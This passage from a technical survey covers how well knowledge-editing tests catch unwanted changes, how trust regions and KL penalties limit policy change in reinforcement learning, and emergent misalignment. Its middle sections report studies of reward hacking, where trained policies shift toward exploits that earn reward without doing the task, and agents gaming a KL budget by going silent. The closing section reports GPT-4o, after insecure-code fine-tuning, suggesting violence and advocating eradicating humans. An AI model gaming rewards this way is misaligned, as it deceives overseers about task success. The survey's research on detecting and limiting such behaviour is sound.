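2. A program wrote a corpus of 204 million tokens covering 100,000 facts. Some sentences were false, but the right answer to each question was always the most frequent one.
3. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this corpus alone. It memorised more than 90% of the facts.
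4. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, to calculate what a rational reader should believe before and after each edit.
5. They made the edits in the transformer by fine-tuning its feed-forward matrices and compared its answers with the Bayesian ones on 5,000 test cases.

The Bayesian model starts with a count of one for every possible answer and treats each sentence as one more observation. Suppose there are only two schools, and nine sentences say that Ada studied architecture at the first. The first school then has a probability of 10/11. An edit adds many observations, either 1,000 or just enough to raise the probability of the new answer to 0.95. To move Ada to the second school, a law school, with probability 0.95, the edit must add 189 observations, since (1 + 189)/(11 + 189) = 0.95.

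The change then carries over to her occupation as under Jeffrey's rule, with the schools as the groups. If 80% of the architecture graduates and 10% of the law graduates are architects, the probability that Ada is an architect should fall from 0.736 to 0.135.

The results below are for edits that should change the most probable downstream answer. Accuracy is agreement with the Bayesian model's answer, and error is the average difference from its probabilities.

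| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream fact, same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Edited relation, another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Downstream relation, another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The right answers changed and the model apparently went on giving the old ones, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.01 doesn't mean that it forgot the downstream facts. In one case, an edit moved Grace Stone Coates to another university, which should have changed her most probable occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. Over all the edits, including those that should leave the downstream answer unchanged, accuracy on downstream facts fell from 0.93 to 0.76. These edits would have scored almost perfectly on a test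 that covered only the edited prompt and other subjects.

The edit also did not carry over to the statement that the new sentence about Coates "is true". The model's average error on such true/false statements rose from 0.38, which was already poor, to 0.53. Hase and colleagues concede that such a small model lacks some basic logical abilities and that a larger one might do better.

Their Bayesian standard suits the invented world because the program chose each sentence about Coates's occupation using the figures for her school. In the real world, someone who had read in several biographies that Coates was a producer would hardly change their mind about her occupation on learning that the biographies had named the wrong university. The exact answers therefore hold only under one model of how the facts depend on each other, and the researchers say that other Bayesian models are possible.

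### Downstream facts in larger models

Larger models score above 1% but still do poorly. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), in an early summary of RippleEdits, reports scores below 50% for methods that change a model's parameters. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, Huang and colleagues found an average positive ripple rate of 62.5% and a negative ripple rate of 64.7% across five methods. AlphaEdit had the highest negative rate, 71.2%, although its designers built it to protect existing facts. That protection relies on a sample of Wikipedia and evidently does not extend to the facts closest to the edit.

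The result also depends on where the edited fact comes in the reasoning a question requires. Suppose an edit makes Lena Hart a citizen of Japan. Some questions reach this fact only at the last step, so the answer is "Japan", the word the edit trained the model to produce. Others start from it, such as "Who is the head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of?" *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) scores the two kinds separately in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 81–89% of the first kind correctly but only about 30% of the second. The usual score combines both kinds, and in one test set 241 of 300 questions were of the first kind.

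The models had the knowledge they needed for the second kind of question. They recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time, and before editing they knew 86–91% of the facts required for the next step. They also answered 51–54% of the same two-step questions when both facts came from their original training. Shi traced the failure to the model's internal vector for "the country Lena Hart is a citizen of". Fine-tuning had changed the word the model produced at the end without changing much of what later steps depend on. In Qwen2.5, at the layer where the model finishes using this vector for the next step, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, compared with 23% before the edit.

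Training this vector directly to match the new entity raised accuracy on the second kind to 62–71%. In Qwen2.5 it also preserved 66% of the answers about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42% for plain fine-tuning. So improving downstream answers doesn't always reduce locality.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the editing method ROME in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They found that an edit in a late layer can come too late for the next step of the model's reasoning, and that edited models tend to give the new answer even when the question asks for something else. Repeating the edit in more than one place nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions but reduced specificity and fluency somewhat. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that the gap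 between successful editing and successful reasoning is wider in smaller models.

A larger model does not necessarily apply an edited claim in related tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) inserted 24 false claims, one at a time, into a model with 70 billion weights, including the claim that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model seldom applied the claim in such tasks. It did so often after fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Even then, claims that contradicted basic science did not hold up well when the model had to examine them critically.

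### Which facts should change?

Even with a perfect editing method, someone would have to decide what follows from an edit. Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with how researchers define and test model editing, three of which bear directly on minimal change.

One problem is that an edit can lead to many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Making Obama Canadian or making Trudeau American would change only one man's nationality, so counting changed facts produces a tie. Lewis's comparison of possible worlds gives no clear answer either. Denials raise the same problem, because if the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places. An AGM believer can have no opinion, but a language model has to give "American" some probability after "Obama's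 nationality is", and nobody knows the right figure.

The conclusions a new fact supports also depend on background beliefs. Suppose someone has examined everything in the world except one object, and all the ravens she has seen were black. If the last object is a green apple, she can be certain that all ravens are black. If millions of objects remain, the same apple gives her almost no evidence. Two people can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from one observation. Similarly, a surprising answer after an edit may be a reasonable consequence of something else the model learned in training. To check this, the tester would first have to examine the model's background beliefs. Hase and colleagues say no earlier work on editing had done so.

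Edits also lack context. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or conversation to show whether the editor means that the model was wrong all along or that someone has moved the tower. In the first case, which calls for belief revision, the model should stop saying that the tower was built in Seattle, but in the second, which calls for belief update, it should continue to say so.

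Slocum and colleagues reduce the problem by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the new claim is true. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or some mechanism might keep it the same, and the writers can specify which. This seems to be the best available approach because it makes these consequences part of the success condition instead of leaving them to the measure of change.

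### Successful edits without the meaning

A model can also pass the first check without having learned the fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models with nine methods and then asked for the opposite. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the target answer ("English" in this case) after 2,000 edits with MEMIT:

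| Sentence used for the edit | Prompt ending in "is" | Prompt ending in "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| "… is not English" | 81.5% | 97.8% |

The word "not" made surprisingly little difference. In another test, the edited model had to judge whether the new statement was true. On the same dataset, after MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 93.4% of ordinary prompts but judged only 37.3% of statements correctly.

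The paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong. On one of the four datasets, Llama 3 completed only 6.2% of the negated prompts with the target answer after ordinary MEMIT edits. Language models also handle negation poorly before editing, so researchers should run the same test on the original model.

Liu and colleagues blame minimal change itself. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image in a tiny, meaningless way so that a program misclassifies it. A method that looks for the easiest way to produce "English" may find a similar shortcut, such as linking the name "Darrieux" to "English" whatever the rest of the sentence says. They consider this conflict intrinsic to precise editing. But the success condition in these edits covers only cases where the model should output "English". Adding negated and true/false sentences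 to the condition would rule out this shortcut, though it might leave others.

### What locality scores miss

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, by much the same team (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), examined the scores for unrelated facts. Many tests compare the edited model's answer with a dataset's answer instead of the original model's. On ZsRE, a common dataset, only about 33% of the dataset's answers agreed with what Llama 3 said before any editing. Even for those, the wording matched exactly only 0.5% of the time. A test of this kind counts "MIT" as wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

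Another common test asks only whether the old answer is still more probable than the edit's new one. To see how sensitive these tests are, the researchers made 2,000 MEMIT edits with different values of λ, the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving old keys:

| Model | Matches dataset answer | Old answer beats new | KL(old‖new) | Same most probable next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
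| λ = 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| λ = 15,000 | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| λ = 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

The two usual scores barely change, and the unedited model does worst on the first. However, the most probable next token changes for about a quarter of the unrelated prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model's outputs before and after the edit. Their comparison covers only the first token after each prompt and counts harmless rewording as change. It also works only for facts that should stay the same, so downstream facts still need a separate test.

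*CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, reports that a standard locality score was identical in every comparison, an extreme case of an insensitive metric.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the score. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) notes that an edit can spread to a seemingly unrelated fact if the model represents it similarly to the edited one, and that tests built around the edited subject often miss this. Abilities other than recalling facts can suffer too. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used different texts to estimate C, the matrix that determines which directions an edit protects. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, OLMo-2 solved 35.2% of the GSM8K problems with C from Wikipedia and 48.5% with C from a sample of the model's own training mixture. Yet the locality score was slightly better with Wikipedia, at 0.481 against 0.455.

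The difference was much larger after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B. The model solved 10.9% of the problems when Kwon and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when they estimated it from text the model had generated. An editor who looked only at locality could easily choose the worse source.

### Collapse after one edit or a thousand

A single edit can ruin a model. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that China is on the continent of Antarctica, and its perplexity on ordinary text rose fiftyfold. They also tried two edits that are just as false:

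| Edit | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China is located on the continent of Antarctica | One token, at the start | Perplexity rises fiftyfold |
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of Australia | Several tokens, at the start | Almost no change |
| The capital of Germany is Paris | One token, in the middle | No sign of damage |

This fits earlier findings that ROME can fail when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. For China, the denominator in ROME's formula and the size of the weight change were both about a thousand times outside their normal range. The smallest change that meets a condition can still be enormous, and ROME's formula puts no upper limit on the size of an edit.

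With other methods, the damage builds up gradually. When Zhang and colleagues made MEMIT edits to LLaMA3 in batches of 100, both the edits and the model's general ability held up for about ten batches but collapsed almost completely by the twentieth. Testing the model after 500 edits would not have revealed the coming collapse.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with each of five pairings of a model and a method. Three of the pairings ended up at chance on MMLU: Qwen2.5 scored 27.5% with AlphaEdit, and Mistral scored 24.3% with MEMIT and 21.3% with aggressive fine-tuning. Edit success stayed at 1.00 throughout, and locality looked unremarkable. With MEMIT, Qwen2.5 fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%, so a method that does little harm to one model may badly damage another. Anand estimated C from a fifth of the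 usual sample, which may have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit less stable.

MMLU can also miss damage. Qwen2.5's MMLU score was unchanged after 1,000 edits with a gentler form of fine-tuning. But its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% when it had to answer questions about unedited facts from a mixture of correct, outdated and misleading documents. Random weight changes of the same size barely affected its ability to judge which documents to trust, so the size of the change was not the cause. Measuring perplexity as well would at least have shown that something was wrong, because it nearly tripled, from 9.8 to 29.0.

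### What a sufficient check would contain

A tester who wanted to catch all of these failures would need the following:

- **A list made before the edit.** It should say which facts must change, which must stay and which the edit leaves open. Open facts still allow a test of consistency. If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, the model may choose any country, but it has to be the same one for both.
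- **Several ways of asking for the new fact.** These include paraphrases, negations, true/false questions and tasks that use the fact without mentioning it. Downstream questions that end in the edited answer need a separate score from those that start from it.
- **Before-and-after comparisons on well-chosen prompts.** Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, compare whole output distributions on random text. They also test other contexts in which the word they suppressed is the right one. For the Space Needle, that would mean checking that the model can still say "Seattle" elsewhere.
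- **Abilities unlike the edits.** Mathematics, coding, perplexity and the use of retrieved documents each revealed damage that the standard scores missed.
- **Repetition.** Hakimi and colleagues repeat their tests after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits, in three different orders. The order matters: in Mistral, Anand found that the harm to the model's judgment of documents varied more than threefold when only the order of the same 1,000 edits changed.
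- **Fair comparisons.** The unedited model and a random weight change of equal size should take the same tests, and different methods need scores on the same edits. RippleEdits counts only edits that succeeded, so a method that succeeds more often faces a different set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes a case in which one method seemed worse at logical generalization for this reason, and the difference disappeared on the edits that both methods had made successfully.

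The tester still has to weigh successful edits against unwanted changes. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, WISE kept the same most probable next token for 97.7% of unrelated prompts but inserted only 18.0% of the new facts. PMET inserted 99.2% of the facts but kept the same token for only 61.2% of the unrelated prompts. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to introduce a new error than to leave an old one uncorrected.

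## Limiting how far a policy moves in training

An edit has a success condition that a tester can check, such as the model answering "Paris". Reinforcement learning usually has no such condition because the trainer always wants more reward, so a limit on change has to determine where training stops. Trainers limit change in two ways. They keep each new policy close to the one just before it, because that earlier policy produced the data for the step. They also keep the final policy close to a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, because the proxy reward is most reliable there. A policy can stay within the first limit at every step and still move very far from the reference.

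### Keeping each step small

The advantage of an action is how much better it turns out than the policy's average in the same situation. A trainer can estimate advantages only in situations that the old policy reached, and a new policy will reach others. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford addressed this with conservative policy iteration, which mixes a small share of an improved policy into the old one, so that no action's probability moves by more than that share. In 2015 John Schulman and colleagues replaced the mixture with an explicit limit. Their method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), maximises the estimated improvement among policies within a fixed KL divergence of the old one. When the limit is very small, the best step follows the natural gradient.

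Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the guarantee behind this method to language models:

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

T is the length of a response in tokens, and ξ is the largest possible absolute reward. D is the largest change in the policy at any point in a response, measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, a D of only 0.001 makes the subtracted term about 2, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require a D of 0.00007. A second bound subtracts 4ξ times the total change along an average response. If the policy changes by 0.01 at one token per response and nowhere else, this bound subtracts 0.04, while the first subtracts about 200. Even so, the evidence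 that trust regions work in practice comes more from experience than from these guarantees.

TRPO requires too much computation for large models. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs less. It uses the ratio between the new and old probability of each sampled token. PPO stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and stops lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. A typical ε is 0.2. Many people who train language models now use a variant called GRPO. As *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average.

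Qi and colleagues object that the ratio is a poor measure of change when a vocabulary contains many rare tokens:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Stops the push |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Lets it continue |

PPO can block a change of one percentage point in a token's probability while allowing a change of nineteen, because it limits the ratio of the new probability to the old one. This ratio is also unreliable for rare tokens. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical, so the ratio may indicate a large change before the model has changed.

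Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which estimates the divergence instead. Its simplest version checks how far the sampled token's probability has moved. In their tests on competition mathematics with a 30-billion-weight model, it trained more stably than GRPO and scored higher. *BandPO* (2026) keeps the clipping but uses a limit on divergence to set a different permitted range for each probability. *TROLL* (2025) projects the new policy back into the trust region.

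These repairs make sense if the aim is to learn quickly, since useful reasoning steps often begin with improbable tokens. But a trainer worried about rare, harmful responses might prefer a measure that is strict about such tokens.

### Small steps in one direction

Suppose a policy picks a number from a bell curve with variance 1, and training moves only the mean. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so a step with a divergence of 0.01 moves the mean by 0.141. After 200 such steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by 28.3 and the divergence from the starting policy is 400, although the divergences of the individual steps add up to only 2.

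The divergence here grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step went up or down at random, the expected divergence would be 2. Training on a fixed reward is often closer to the quadratic case, because the reward keeps favouring the same responses. A trainer who wants to limit the total change therefore has to measure it from a fixed point.

### Staying near a reference policy

The usual way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the reward. With π for the trained policy, ref for the reference policy and r(y) for the reward of response y, the trainer maximises

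Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(new‖old)

where "new" is π, "old" is ref, and β sets the price of moving away. To find the best policy, define

tilted(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖tilted)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals the tilted distribution. So the best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as a Bayesian calculation in which the reference policy is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence.

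Suppose the reference policy gives a plain answer with probability 0.90, a correct one with 0.09, and an exploit with 0.01. An exploit is a response that earns reward without doing the task, and training that increases such responses at the expense of the task is called reward hacking. The plain answer earns 0 and the correct one earns 1. The best policies are these:

| | Plain answer | Correct answer | Exploit |
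|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.25, exploit earns 1 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| β = 0.25, exploit earns 2 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| β = 1, exploit earns 2 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

When the exploit earns the same reward as the correct answer, both probabilities grow by the same factor, so correct answers still outnumber exploits 9 to 1 whatever the value of β. This is Jeffrey's rule again, with reward levels as the groups. When the exploit earns a reward of 2, a low β puts most of the probability on the exploit and a high β leaves most of it on the plain answer. No value of β raises the probability of the correct answer above 0.32.

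Whether preserving the ratio is good depends on what the reference policy got right. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) treats it as an advantage, because an unusual but correct solution keeps its share among the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with training a model on the outputs of a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, which tends to make common solutions even more common. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a drawback, because if an image generator's reference policy makes one of two equally good images very improbable, the best penalised policy does too.

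GARDO therefore replaces the reference policy from time to time with a recent version of the trained one. This can undo the limit. If training reaches the best policy in each round, four rounds with β = 1 and a new reference each time give the same result as one round with β = 0.25, since the factors exp(r) multiply to exp(4r). In the table, the exploit would go from 0.06 after the first round to 0.84 after the fourth. As another safeguard, GARDO concentrates the penalty on the roughly 10% of samples whose reward looks least trustworthy because other reward models rate them much lower. This depends on those other models not sharing the same mistake.

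Some methods stay near the reference policy without an explicit penalty. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N responses and a program picks the one with the highest reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of log N − 1 + 1/N on the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the reference policy, which is 3.6 for N = 100. But if the exploit in the example earns a reward of 2, the program will pick it whenever it is among the 100 responses, which happens 63% of the time.

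A trainer can also fine-tune the model only on successful responses. If exploits count as successes, this gives 0.90 correct answers and 0.10 exploits, the same 9 to 1 ratio as before. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this procedure amounts to a trust region whose size comes from the data. The region can be very small. When two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the model picks each equally often, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo measures change with chi-squared divergence rather than KL divergence, and the difference matters most for rare actions.

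### How fast a rare action can become common

The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(new‖old) = Σ (new − old)² / old

which is the formula for the squared Fisher length, applied to changes of any size. Dividing by the old probability makes it very expensive to increase a rare action. Russo shows that, under a fixed limit, an action with old probability δ can rise to a probability of order √δ. Under a fixed limit on KL(new‖old) it can rise to order 1/log(1/δ). For an action with a probability of one in a million, these are 0.001 and 0.07, leaving constants aside.

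The next table gives exact values for a limit of 0.1 on each measure, assuming that all other actions keep their proportions. A limit of 0.1 is not equally strict on every measure, so the useful comparison is between the two columns.

| Measure, with a limit of 0.1 | An action at 0.001 can rise to | An action at 0.000001 can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| χ²(new‖old) | 0.011 | 0.0003 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.037 | 0.012 |
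| KL(old‖new) | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Total variation | 0.101 | 0.100 |

The last two measures hardly distinguish an action the old policy took once in a thousand cases from one it took once in a million. TRPO uses KL(old‖new), which mainly stops the new policy from dropping actions the old one took. That is reasonable for a small step, but it offers little protection against an exploit that the reference policy almost never used.

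Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. This is worse than a limit on KL(new‖old), which at least ensures that whatever is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

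There is also a positive argument for chi-squared. A reward model is a program that learns from human judgments to score responses, and its errors are usually smallest on the kind of responses it learned from. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that its average error on the trained policy's responses is at most

√(1 + χ²) × its root-mean-square error on the training data

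where χ² compares the trained policy's responses with the training data. Suppose the exploit that earns 2 is really worth 0, and the rewards for the other answers are right. On responses from the reference policy, the root-mean-square error is only 0.2, because the exploit is so rare. For the policy that uses the exploit 84% of the time, √(1 + χ²) is 8.4, so the limit is 1.68. The actual average error is 1.67, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

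A strict limit on rare actions also holds back rare correct answers. Chi-squared divergence is no better than KL divergence for distinguishing these answers from other rare actions.

Tang and colleagues also examine the common practice of capping each response's log ratio when estimating the KL penalty from sampled responses. Trainers do this because a few extreme values would make training unstable. The cap reduces noise but introduces an error that more samples do not remove. It also makes the penalty too small for the responses whose probability has grown most.

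### Reward hacking under a penalty

There is good evidence that distance from the reference policy matters. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues trained models on a proxy reward and scored them with a separate "real" reward. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the real reward rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew. A KL penalty can stop training before the decline, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave it out.

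*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why the penalty cannot be a complete defence. It considers training in which a verifier, a program that checks answers, accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. If the accepted wrong responses were relabelled as correct and the correct ones as wrong, training would proceed identically, because the verifier and the reference policy would be the same. But an update that reduced accepted wrong responses under the original labels would reduce correct responses under the swapped ones. So no method that relies only on the verifier and the policy can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. This includes a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

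The bound on the amount is also weak unless β is large. If the reference policy's responses pass the verifier with probability 0.1 and training starts from that policy, the KL divergence stays below 0.9/β. For β = 0.25, this places no limit on the probability of exploits. For β = 10, it limits the change in this probability to at most 0.21, but then the probability of the correct answer in the example rises only from 0.090 to 0.098.

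In one experiment, a small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only at the end. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers corrected the training using labels for a quarter of the accepted responses, showing whether they were fully correct, 95.2% of responses to test prompts were correct.

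The formula for the best penalised policy does not predict the 2.2%. Correct answers and copied hints earned the same reward, so their ratio should have stayed about even for any β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) investigate why real training departs from the formula in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for all of them.

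| | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.128 |
| After, with a separate wrong answer for each problem | 0.025 |
| After, with one wrong answer for all problems | 0.160 |

All the problems use the same weights, so when the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on every problem, and when the verifier rejects it, less likely. A mistake that the verifier accepts on only one problem is thus likely to disappear, while nothing lowers the probability of a mistake that it accepts on all of them. The 0.160 is an average over ten runs that ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, so on its own it is weak evidence of growth. With GRPO the increase was much clearer, at 0.66 above the starting value. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the difference between separate and shared mistakes disappeared.

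They also added a KL penalty to the runs with separate mistakes. With β = 0.3, the share of wrong answers went back to its value before reinforcement learning, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The experiment shows that a smaller change can be worse, since the penalty prevented a change that everyone would want. The model was tiny and the researchers had planted the mistakes, so the figures may not carry over to large models.

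If the direction of change is what matters, one could try to restrict it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of weight movement changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Keeping the updates within directions taken from a clean reference delayed the hacking. Someone still has to know which reference is clean, which fits the argument about swapped labels.

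### Extreme rewards and single decisions

Unlike a verifier's reward, a reward model's score may have no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t², so that a score above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 increases the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. The same gain requires even less divergence if the policy favours still higher scores. The average score can therefore become arbitrarily high while the policy's behaviour barely changes, which leaves the policy hardly more useful than before.

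If the chance of scoring above t is e^−t instead, the tail is light, and a gain of 10 made this way requires a KL divergence of nearly 10, however extreme the responses are. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the best penalised policy becomes more and more useful as β falls. They admit that errors in practice are probably not independent.

To find out which case applies, they scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with an open reward model. The scores looked approximately normal, which would make them light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of about 13. So the extreme failure did not seem to be a risk for that reward model, and capping the reward rules it out. But a cap does not prevent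 ordinary reward hacking, which can happen at low rewards, as in the earlier example, where the exploit earned only 2.

Another weakness comes from comparing actions rather than their results. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions, one of which decides whether it enters a closed room. If training raises the probability of entering from 1% to 99%, the KL divergence for that decision is 4.5, but the average over all the actions is only 0.0045, even though the robot spends the rest of its time somewhere else. *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors, showed that a penalty on action probabilities can be ineffective, according to Kwa and colleagues. It proposed measuring how often the policy visits each state instead, which would register the robot's move. Kwa and colleagues add that KL divergence between visited states has the same problem with heavy tails.

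### When the reference policy is an imitation

A language model's reference policy only approximates the people whose writing it learned to predict. Suppose a careful person would never take some action, a model that imitates her gives it a probability of 1% as a hedge, and the trained policy also takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the imitation is zero for the trained policy and 0.01 for the person, but the trained policy's divergence from the person is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a case like this to show that a policy can be close to an imitation without being close to the person.

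Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then maximises reward. No past data can distinguish the two, so the imitator must give the longer one non-negligible weight. An agent can wait for such an event and then act as the longer program would. It incurs the KL penalty for this only once, and the size of the penalty depends mainly on how much longer the program is. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

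Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral, which served as the reference policy and also played a student in conversation with an agent playing a teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Instead of a penalty, the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the reference policy would do once in 22,000 conversations.

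The agents with a budget of 20 learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the departure from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because Mixtral also predicts more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. The agents with a budget of 10 did the same less consistently. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the agents in 89% of cases for the budget of 20 and 85% for the budget of 10.

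The divergence per token was smaller in longer conversations, but empty messages were about as frequent with a budget of 10 and more frequent with a budget of 20. A trainer who monitors only the average divergence per token would therefore miss the problem. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from maximising reward, and Mixtral is far from an ideal imitator.

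Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference policy as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the reference policy never makes an action more likely than the person would, so a KL limit against it is at least as strict as one against the person. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large model, and an agent that follows it would miss good ideas that the person might never have had.

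## Keeping fine-tuning narrow

People usually fine-tune a language model to teach it one new behaviour, and they want the rest of its behaviour to stay the same. Limiting the size of the change helps only if the measure of size reflects changes in that other behaviour. Measures based on weights, activations and output probabilities differ greatly in how well they do this, and the trainer's choice of prompts to measure on also matters.

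The best-known failure is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and co-authors discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated eradicating humans. In the original results, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48 (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the harmful behavior on unrelated subjects disappeared.

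### A small change in weights, a large one in behaviour

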